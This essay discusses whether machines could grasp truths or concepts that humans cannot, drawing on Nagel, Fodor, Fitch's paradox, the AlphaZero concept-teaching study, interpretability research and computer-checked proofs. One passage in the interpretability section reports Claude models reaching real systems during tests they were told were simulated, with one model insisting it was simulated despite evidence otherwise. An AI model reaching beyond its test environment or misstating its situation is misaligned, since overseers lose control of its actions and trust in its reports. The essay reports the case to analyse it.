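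Maitzen's correspondent doubted a similar example, in which nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. The correspondent pointed out that real nine-year-olds are clever and perhaps only lack time. A brain that stayed nine years old forever but kept learning might eventually understand the equations. This may be true of real children, but Nagel's argument needs only the possibility of people who would never understand them.

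Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths we cannot comprehend but does not answer the reasons for giving up that belief. He compares this to answering an argument for determinism by explaining why people naturally believe in free will. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward's complaint is fair, but an argument that would lead Nagel's imaginary people to a false conclusion must be flawed, even if nobody has found the flaw.

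Edward offers a different example. A child who knows how to play chess watches one player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and explain how. She knows what every word in the explanation means but cannot follow it, even when they demonstrate it on the board. They test her on other games and find that she can follow such explanations only in simple positions, and that this will never change.

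Someone who can understand a checkmate in two moves might not understand one in four, because there is far more to explain. If the losing player has 30 legal replies at every turn, a complete explanation has to cover 30 lines of play for a checkmate in two moves and 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, for one in four. A good player sees at once that most of these lines don't matter, but the child may never learn to see this.

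So a person may never be able to understand a truth stated in her own language. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* uses this to separate the claim that we can translate every true sentence of another language into ours from the claim that one of us could conceive of everything there is. Davidson accepts the first, but he could consistently reject the second. In that case, a machine might state its greatest discovery in plain English and leave every English speaker in the child's position, unable to understand it.

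Writers on this question sometimes cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. On a common reading, he meant that we share too little of a lion's way of life to see the point of what it said. Davidson would ask why we should call it talking if we could not understand it. Either way, the example gives no reason to think that a lion has thoughts too difficult for us.

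### What a hearer can represent

The first step of the limits argument is ambiguous. "A form that she can represent" could mean a form that uses only the concepts she already has, or any form within her representational capacity.

If it means her present stock, the step is false, because teachers constantly relay things that their students could not have represented a month earlier. Diophantus had no concept of a complex number, but a patient teacher could have asked him to think about pairs of whole numbers, and to multiply them by this rule:

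(a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

He already had everything the rule requires except negative numbers. The pair (0, 1) multiplied by itself gives (−1, 0), so it behaves like the square root of −1. He could have built the Gaussian integers from arithmetic he knew.

If the phrase means her whole capacity, the step is much more plausible, but the argument no longer helps us tell what lies outside that capacity. If a machine spent a year explaining a theory to physicists and they still did not follow it, that would show that the explanation went beyond their current concepts. Concluding that the theory is beyond their capacity would mean switching from one meaning of the phrase to the other.

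Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, asks whether there are facts that nobody could know, and finds something paradoxical in the idea of cognitive limits. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, discusses Rescher's view that we can never know that a particular scientific question will stay unanswered forever. Aristotle, though extremely clever, could not have considered a question in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and matter. Future scientists will probably have concepts that are just as inaccessible to us, so we cannot tell what they will be able to answer.

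Raleigh finds this fairly persuasive, but notices that Rescher then contradicts his own claim that we cannot identify unanswerable questions. Rescher gives an example of one, the question of whether there are any questions that science can never settle.

Step 1 also leaves out the ways people can use a sentence without understanding it. Someone who knows no Hungarian can memorize a Hungarian sentence, repeat it and write it down for someone who does. People can also defer to experts about things they don't understand, as they do with quarks. If a machine reports that a property it calls Q causes late frosts, a farmer with good enough reason to trust it may even know that Q causes them without being able to explain what Q is.

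The limits argument is more convincing about understanding than about knowledge. A machine might give people a true sentence that nobody could fully grasp, and they might know that it was true, but it could not give them an understanding that no human mind could have.

### Whether teaching can add to what people can think

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that learning never gives anyone a concept that is really new.

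1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and to test that hypothesis.
2. Nobody can form a hypothesis without already being able to represent what it states.
3. So to learn a concept, one must already be able to represent whatever the concept represents.
4. So learning cannot increase the range of things that a mind can represent, which Fodor calls its expressive power.

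Suppose a child has to work out which cards an experimenter calls "zibs". She guesses that a zib is a red circle, and more cards confirm her guess. The word is new to her, but she could not have made the guess without the concepts of red and circle. Fodor inferred that any concept people cannot build out of others must be innate. He thought these included most concepts that single words express, but critics found it hard to believe that anyone is born with the concept of a carburettor.

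If Fodor is right, a machine that taught us would only help us combine concepts we already had, at least potentially. This could still teach us a lot, as the pairs of whole numbers show. But if the machine's theory depended on a basic concept that people lacked, teaching could not supply it.

The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees, and her main evidence comes from how children learn to count. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that infants have one system for tracking up to three or four objects and another for roughly estimating larger quantities, neither of which can represent exactly seven objects.

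Many two-year-olds can recite the first few number words with little idea of what they mean. A child who counts confidently to five may hand over a fistful of toys when someone asks for three. Over many months, she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At about three and a half or four, she realizes that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. She can then think about exactly seven things, which Carey says she could not do earlier. Carey calls this kind of learning "bootstrapping". The child first memorizes the words in order, and their places in the list later help give them meaning.

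A defender of Fodor can reply that the child could not have realized that each number word stands for one more than the last unless she could already think of "one more". The first few number words also fit other rules. The numbers might start again after twelve, for example, as the hours do on a clock. Something must lead her to the right rule, and it may be the very concept she is supposed to be acquiring. Carey answers that people do not learn only by testing hypotheses they can already state. This seems right as a criticism of Fodor's first step, but it leaves much of how bootstrapping works unexplained.

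The limits argument holds whether Fodor or Carey is right, because representational capacity includes everything that people could come to represent by any route. But their dispute affects how we might find the limits of that capacity. On Fodor's view, a complete list of our innate concepts and the ways we can combine them would be enough. On Carey's view, we would also have to know what people could construct by learning, which is much harder to predict.

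Carey's account also gives people a reason to repeat things they do not understand. Children recite numbers long before they understand them, and reciting is part of how they learn to. A generation of physicists who could only manipulate the symbols in a machine's theory might likewise be in the early stages of learning it.

### Truths that people can understand but never know

A proof that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 shows that people can comprehend some things they could never know, which is easy to overlook in the limits argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the idea in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified only in 2005 as Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computation.

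Suppose that a machine counts the leaves on an oak tree one summer, gets an even number and tells nobody. The leaves fall and rot, and no person ever finds out. The following sentence is then true:

The number of leaves was even, and no human ever knows that it was even.

Let p stand for "the number of leaves was even" and Kp for "some human, at some time, knows that p". The sentence is then "p and not Kp". Suppose some human knew this conjunction.

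1. She would know both halves, including p, so Kp would be true.
2. People can know only what is true, so the second half would also be true, and Kp would be false.
3. Kp cannot be both true and false, so no human can know the sentence.

This proof doesn't rule out the machine knowing it, because K covers only humans. The machine would have to be sure that no person would ever find out. That is difficult while humans are alive, but the machine could be sure once the last human had died.

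Suppose instead that the machine tries to tell Anna. If she believes the whole sentence on good grounds, she now knows that the number was even, so the second half is false. That half covers all of time, so it was false all along. If she does not come to know that the number was even, the machine has failed to tell her. Either way, the machine can never tell her this sentence as a truth.

The machine could tell her that the number was even, or it could tell her only that there is some fact about the oak that no human will ever know. Raleigh points out that we can know there are truths we do not know, but we cannot know of any particular claim both that it is true and that we do not know it.

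Yet Anna understands the sentence perfectly, since it is about leaves, even numbers and what people know. She also understands the sentence that puts "odd" in place of "even". If she knows that no human will ever find out whether the number was even or odd, she knows that one of these two sentences is true, but she can never know which.

The proof also counts against one version of the strong conclusion, the claim that every truth could at least become known to people. Fitch's general result is that if every truth can be known by somebody, then every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time. Since people will never learn every truth about every oak tree, some truths could never become human knowledge. These truths may still be ordinary and easy to understand.

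Philosophers disagree about how serious this result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Williamson, who calls it an "embarrassment" to philosophers who tie truth to what people could know, since they had overlooked a simple counterexample. Some of these philosophers adopt intuitionistic logic in response, in which one cannot always prove a statement by deriving a contradiction from its denial. This blocks the final step to the conclusion that every truth is known. But the example of the oak still stands, because even in intuitionistic logic nobody can know "p and not Kp". To escape that, they would also have to allow, as the philosopher JC Beall does, that somebody might both know and not know the same thing.

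*Necessary limits to knowledge* (Routley, 2010) uses Fitch's proof to argue that there are limits to any knowledge, human or non-human. For example, no machine can know both that the number of leaves was even and that no person or machine ever knows this. There could also be truths of the form "p, and no machine ever knows that p", which a person might know but a machine could not. So the proof does not support the idea that machines understand more than we do.

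### Whether a machine returns only what people put in

Another argument starts from the limits of the people who make a machine, and reaches a more comforting conclusion.

1. A machine returns only what people have put into it.
2. People can comprehend what they put in.
3. So people can comprehend whatever the machine returns.

The best-known source for the first step is Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. Turing (1950) quotes her as writing that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what "we know how to order it to perform". She was not discussing what people can comprehend. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark left open whether a later machine might think for itself. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer,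 so with enough speed and memory it could have imitated such a machine.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly, for example by assuming that the voltage was the same in two places. He thought that people who denied that machines could surprise us mistakenly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact.

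This is why the third step does not follow from the first two. Anyone who learns the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information that determines whether White can always force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. Edward's child could understand each rule and type it into a computer, and the computer could find a checkmate in four moves that she could never follow.

Surprise alone is weaker evidence than this. Turing could presumably find his mistake about the voltages and understand the result that had surprised him. He also described a small program he had written that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. But the program was puzzling only to people who could not see it, and Turing could have explained every line.

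Step 1 is harder to accept for machines that learn. Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He compared minds to piles of radioactive material. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Similarly, most people respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few develop it into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could also develop ideas this way, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument that it could.

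He had no large learning machine to examine. Programmers have since built many, and some have learned from material that no person gave them. AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself, so its makers could not identify its concepts just by recalling what they had put in.

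## Whether people can learn the concepts machines form

AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person without studying human games. If it formed concepts that people lack, researchers might be able to find them in its network and teach them to human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

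Many of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar to people. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes, simple programs that try to predict from a network's internal state whether a position has some feature that chess players talk about. The probes worked for many human concepts, so some of those concepts probably come from the game itself and not from the way people teach it. But a probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. To find concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues needed a method that did not start with a human label.

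### Looking for concepts without naming them

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with everything irrelevant removed. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks of birds. A network's internal state is a list of numbers, and they assume that the network stores each concept as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They accept that this method may miss concepts stored in a more complicated way.

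They found the weights by studying how AlphaZero plans. Before it moves, it explores a tree of possible moves and replies and settles on one line of play. If it prefers that line because the line increases some concept, then positions along it should score higher than positions along a line it rejected. Suppose the state is (4, 7, 1) after the chosen line and (5, 2, 1) after the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 7 and 2, which is the right order. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 4 and 5, which is the wrong order. The weights (1, 1, 0) also give the right order, 11 and 7, but they use more of the state than they need. In general, the problem is to

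minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the states after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that is the best among its neighbours is also the best overall.

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them was arbitrary. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that split from it only after a move or two. These extra comparisons made a single list of weights less likely to mix several concepts.

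Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games to decide which parts of the network to search. They passed both sets through the network and counted the independent directions in which its internal states varied. In two late layers, the states varied in more directions for AlphaZero's games than for the human games. The researchers treat this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so they looked for new concepts in those layers.

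They then filtered the candidates twice. First, they trained another AI agent, which did not already know the concept, on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this student got better at similar positions. Positions chosen with random weights did not help it. Second, they kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. In the first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand.

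### An unexpected queen move

Schut and colleagues illustrate one of the surviving concepts with a chess position. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, which is exposed on the square f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 (Qc1) so that White can regroup on the other side of the board.

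The move begins the only plan AlphaZero finds that keeps White's advantage. It looks wrong because it takes pressure off the black king and the plan is slow enough to give Black time to respond. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres of the pieces across the whole board, but warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

So they gave the grandmasters positions like this one as puzzles, rather than trying to put the concepts into words, and relied on the players to notice what the solutions had in common.

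### Four champions, before and after

In the experiment's three phases, the grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally solved more puzzles that called for the same concepts. Three of the players had 12 puzzles per phase, or 36 in total, and the fourth had 16 per phase, or 48 in total. The scores in the 2023 version were as follows.

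| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. If the teaching had done nothing and each player had been as likely to get worse as better, all four would have improved about one time in 16. The first player's result is harder to attribute to luck. If the five puzzles this player solved had been scattered at random among the player's 24 puzzles, all five would have come after the teaching about one time in 54.

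Schut and colleagues describe no control group of human players. Their random positions were a control only for the AI student. Even without luck or learning, the grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up or had worked out what sort of puzzle the researchers liked. After a dozen examples in which the obvious attacking move was wrong, a strong player might stop playing it. A better test would show some players AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then give everyone the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present the result as a proof of concept.

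Despite these doubts, the experiment is reasonable evidence that people can learn some of the things a machine has discovered before them. We would expect world champions to learn something from studying a stronger player's moves.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

A player can choose the same move as AlphaZero without understanding why it is good, just as a student can pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test by noticing that it is usually the longest. Schut and colleagues partly allowed for this by marking a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But AlphaZero doesn't produce explanations in words, so nobody could check the players' explanations against it. And a player who finds the right plan in five puzzles out of twelve has at best a partial grasp of the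 concept.

It is also unclear how new the concepts were. The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games, so it measured what people play, and people may understand more than they play. A grandmaster might know that a queen can retreat in the middle of an attack but almost never think it wise. Three of the four players solved some of the puzzles before any teaching.

Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional human principles. They suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position and so overlook them elsewhere, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. If so, the grandmasters may have learned when to use concepts they already had. This would fit Fodor's view that learning only combines concepts a person can already represent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence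 about whether a machine could teach people a concept that was not built from their existing ones.

Schut and colleagues describe their aim as expanding what humans can represent, but the grandmasters already had the capacity to represent anything they learned. The researchers also picked students likely to succeed. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can do some things only with guidance, and they expected AlphaZero's concepts to be within that range for the best players in the world. A much weaker player, such as Edward's child, who could never follow a checkmate in four moves, would presumably have learned nothing from Qc1.

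The filters limit the result further. Nobody tried to teach the grandmasters the concepts that the AI student had failed to learn, which might have included one that people could never grasp. But the 97.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us. The 2023 version connects the high figure with how the researchers chose the student, so many of the rejected concepts may have been teachable. Some may not have been concepts at all, because a computer can find weights that fit a set of inequalities even if those weights mean nothing.

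The student was also a machine, so the first filter may have let through concepts that people cannot learn and removed others that they could learn easily. The teaching did fail for one of the concepts that passed, though perhaps only because the lesson used so few puzzles. Success with a small, selected set of concepts also gives little support even to the weak version of Explanatory Optimism, which covers most of a machine's important behaviour.

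### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provided a larger but less controlled test. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. Strong Go programs soon became widely available, and professionals began to study with them.

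Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves were more often good.

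This evidence avoids some of the weaknesses of the chess study. It covers a whole profession over many years, and the players were trying to win real games. But no experimenter decided who would study with a program, and other things about professional Go changed in the same years. The improvement suggests that players learned something from the machines, but they may only have memorized the openings that programs play most often, without understanding why they work.

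### Where human labels stop fitting

Other researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow as machines improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead at possible moves. They trained probes at several of the network's 18 layers to detect six ideas from chess strategy, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away).

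The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy was usually only 50 to 65 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, drift towards "alien representations".

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that simple probes detect human concepts less well in the late layers but doesn't identify anything that replaces them. The late layers might contain the same concepts in a form that these probes cannot detect. Or the network might no longer need them, because once it has used its knight's outpost to choose a move, it may need to keep only the move.

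A second experiment makes it doubtful that the network has gone beyond human understanding. Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorized openings are useless. The probes they had trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions, with the best probe for knight outposts falling from about 84 to 72 per cent. The network also plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, though the same strategic ideas apply. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies on memorized patterns. If they are right, some of the network's concepts that look alien may be narrower than the human ones, and a grandmaster would gain very little from learning them.

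### Finding something without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria that a representation in a language model would have to meet to count as one that people cannot interpret.

1. Researchers can identify the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of what the structure means, although the structure itself is stable.

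The first two criteria are demanding but familiar. For example, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. Interventions like these matter because a structure can match a concept without affecting the model's computation. In experiments on artificial languages, Abhinav Menon and colleagues found features that correlated with understandable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

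Almost any interference with a network changes its output, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing each intervention with an equally large push in a random direction. They also recommend using one set of data to choose a candidate structure and predict its effect, then testing the prediction on another set, because someone who tries thousands of structures will find a few with striking effects by luck.

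A representation could meet the first two criteria without being alien. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use the circle in calculations, such as working out what day comes four days after Friday. If researchers had found the circle without knowing which words lay on it, they could have measured its shape and changed the model's answers by moving its state around the circle, but they could not have said what it represented until someone noticed that it had seven points, one for each day of the week.

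This is why the third criterion matters most, but it is also the weakest of the three because it depends on the methods researchers have at the time. A structure could meet it this year and fail it next year if someone thinks of a better description. The criteria can identify good candidates for study, but they cannot distinguish a concept that people have not yet named from one that they never could.

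Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples of "xeno-representations", their term for representations with no adequate counterpart among human concepts. One is a structure that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a particular letter. Another is a set of internal states in a model that seem unrelated but are interchangeable, so that replacing one with another hardly affects what happens next. The first example does not fit their definition. They admit that people could describe it completely, and it is strange only because nobody would have thought to look for it.

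Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of a xeno-representation. Their closest real example involves the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, which reached real computer systems during security tests they had been told were simulated. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. People can understand the question of whether a situation is real, and Pierucci and colleagues say explicitly that this case is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

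### Whether researchers have looked in the right way

The lack of a confirmed case would be more informative if researchers had been looking for one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most methods begin with a human concept. Probes need examples labelled by people, and other methods compare two sets of texts that a researcher chose for a recognizable difference, such as honesty. Even when a program finds structures without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can sensibly name what it finds. These methods will mostly find human concepts, whatever else a network contains.

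Pierucci and colleagues ask why, if networks can organize information in so many ways, nearly everything found in them looks familiar. Their answer is that researchers have searched mainly where familiar things are. They compare the puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why, in such a large universe, nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrials.

Researchers have searched only part of what machines learn, so the existing results may not cover every concept machines form. But an incomplete search is not evidence that the unexamined part contains concepts alien to people. There is also some evidence against this from AlphaZero, which learned from no human games. If human concepts were only a product of human culture, they should not have appeared in AlphaZero, but researchers found some there.

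Networks that learn from one another may be a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts than networks that learn from human writing. Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained agents to cooperate by exchanging messages, and they did their task almost perfectly in a code that people could hardly interpret. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela began with agents that communicated in human language, but the language drifted from ordinary usage when the researchers rewarded the agents only for success at the task. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such training could also reshape the concepts behind the messages. But an unfamiliar code can express familiar thoughts, as shorthand does.

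Schut and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because it finds concepts without using human labels. Their results also reveal a gap in the third criterion. The concept behind Qc1 comes close to meeting all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria: it is stable enough to appear in many positions, it helps an AI student play better, and the best description of it is rough. Yet grandmasters seem to have learned concepts of this kind from examples. People can recognize a friend's walk from across a street without being able to describe it, and a concept that resists description may be just as easy to learn.

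### What would count as an alien concept

Suppose the frost-forecasting network relies on an internal property, Q, that no meteorologist can interpret. Researchers would have to rule out several more ordinary explanations before concluding that Q is an alien concept.

Q might be a quirk of the machine with no connection to the weather. To test this, researchers could train other networks separately and check whether Q appeared in them too, and whether removing it made all their forecasts worse. If Q appeared in several networks, it would probably track something real, though people might still be able to understand it.

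The label might be poor. One can test a description by giving it to someone who has nothing else to go on and asking them to predict when Q will be active in weather records they have not seen. Researchers have partly automated this kind of test with Natural Language Autoencoders, which turn a network's internal state into a description in words and then try to reconstruct the state from the words alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much the description preserved. A single successful description would show that Q is not alien, but if every description failed, either words might be inadequate or the program might just be bad at writing descriptions.

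Q might also be too long to take in, like the billion-step proof. It could be a weighted sum of 500 temperatures and pressures, which nobody could calculate in their head. Every term would still be familiar, and a meteorologist could study the sum by changing one term at a time. One of Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical structures is similar. It combines ordinary features (the depth of a clause, the position of a word, the punctuation and the length of the text) in a way that no grammatical term covers.

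If Q survived all this, researchers could try to teach it by example, as Schut and colleagues did. They would show people many weather records, tell them in which ones Q was active, and test them on new records. An AI student would learn from the same examples, and a control group of people would study a different concept that the AI student found just as hard. If both succeeded, but people who studied Q for years with good teachers never did better than guessing, then lack of effort, bad examples and difficulty would be poor explanations. The obstacle would seem to lie in how human minds form concepts.

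This would be strong evidence of an alien concept, though a single group of people who later learned Q would overturn it.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but the chess study already has some of the parts. Some or all of the four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, did not learn one concept that an AI student had learned from examples, as the first filter required. It would be worth testing whether they could learn it with more than a few puzzles.

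## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

When a grandmaster explained why one of AlphaZero's moves was good, nobody could be sure the explanation was right. Mathematics allows a cleaner test of what people can learn from machines, because a computer can verify a proof whether or not anyone understands it. Mathematicians have had proofs like this for fifty years, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce them for some of the field's most famous problems.

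### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a lot of help from a computer.

Their strategy is easier to follow with six colours. Every map contains a region with at most five neighbours. Suppose some maps needed more than six colours, and consider one with the fewest regions. If we merge a region that has at most five neighbours into one of them, the new map has fewer regions, so six colours are enough for it. When we restore the merged region, its neighbours use at most five colours, which leaves one for it. Six colours are therefore enough for the original map, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs more than six.

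With four colours, this argument works for a region with three neighbours but fails for one with five. Appel and Haken therefore listed nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of regions and showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of them. A computer then ran for more than 1,000 hours to show that such a map could not contain any of them.

A mathematician can learn this plan in an afternoon. Going through all the cases would take far longer and would not reveal why they all work out. Avigad quotes the geometer William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", in addition to knowing that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. Thurston compared this desire to the experience of people new to computers who print the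 first 10,000 primes and then discover that they never really wanted a list of answers.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematical knowledge is. He thought earlier proofs had all been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read them from beginning to end and see that they worked. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. People believed it partly because they had evidence that the computer was reliable, the kind of evidence a physicist has about her instruments. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must accept that mathematical knowledge can rest on something like an experiment.

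Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who starts announcing that some of his proofs are too long to publish but that he has checked them himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of the results, but they trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason for believing a theorem. Tymoczko thought that Martian mathematics would then no longer be mathematics as we know it. He also thought that appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon, though people had better grounds for trusting the computer.

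The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is only how people find out that it is one, so a proof too long to survey is still a proof. This seems right, but Tymoczko's point about knowledge still holds, because people's grounds for believing the theorem include facts about a machine. Their grounds for believing long human proofs are fairly similar, however. Someone who has spent a year reading one relies on her memory of the early chapters, and usually on colleagues who checked the parts she skipped.

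Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked every logical step. But both proofs needed a computer to go through the cases, so neither satisfied the desire that Thurston described.

### Two hundred terabytes

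The four-colour proof at least has a plan that people can appreciate. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a much longer proof with less of a plan. Their problem was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third.

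"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" (2016) asks whether every whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. It proves that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The first part is easy to check, because a short program can test a colouring that works. The second part requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers used symmetry and logical shortcuts to reduce these to about a trillion cases, and a supercomputer went through them in about two days. The full record takes up 200 terabytes, or about 67 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

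Another program checked the record, so there is little doubt that the result is true. But nobody can explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 and not at, say, 9,000. There may be no reason other than that every case fails.

### What formal verification guarantees

Gonthier's method, formal verification, uses a computer to check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Someone first writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from what came before. The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from an AI that made thousands of bad guesses before finding it.

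Teams of volunteers used to spend months translating existing written proofs into Lean. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, AI can now write the code, and researchers have begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have a readable proof.

The kernel checks whatever statement it receives, which may not be the one that people care about. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. She should write this:

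For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime.

By mistake she writes this instead:

For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.

The second statement is trivially true, because p does not have to be prime. If N is 100, then p = 102 works. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but she would have learned nothing about pairs of primes.

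Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thinks people should ask about a formal proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, for example by running the proof through several kernels that different people wrote. A person still has to answer the first by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. Formal verification is so useful because she does not have to read the proof, but for the same reason she learns very little from it about why the theorem is true.

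### A refutation that people soon explained

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart.

In a square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. A finer grid can give more. If the spacing is 1/√65, moving 8 steps across and 1 up ends exactly one unit away, because 8² + 1² = 65, and so does moving 7 across and 4 up, because 7² + 4² = 65. Counting all directions, each point away from the edge now has 16 others at distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the improvement is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could do much better, so the number of pairs would grow like n raised to a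 power that approaches 1.

The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this amount could be 0.014. The resulting gain, n to the power 0.014, is about 1.2 when n is a million and 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, and it grows without limit.

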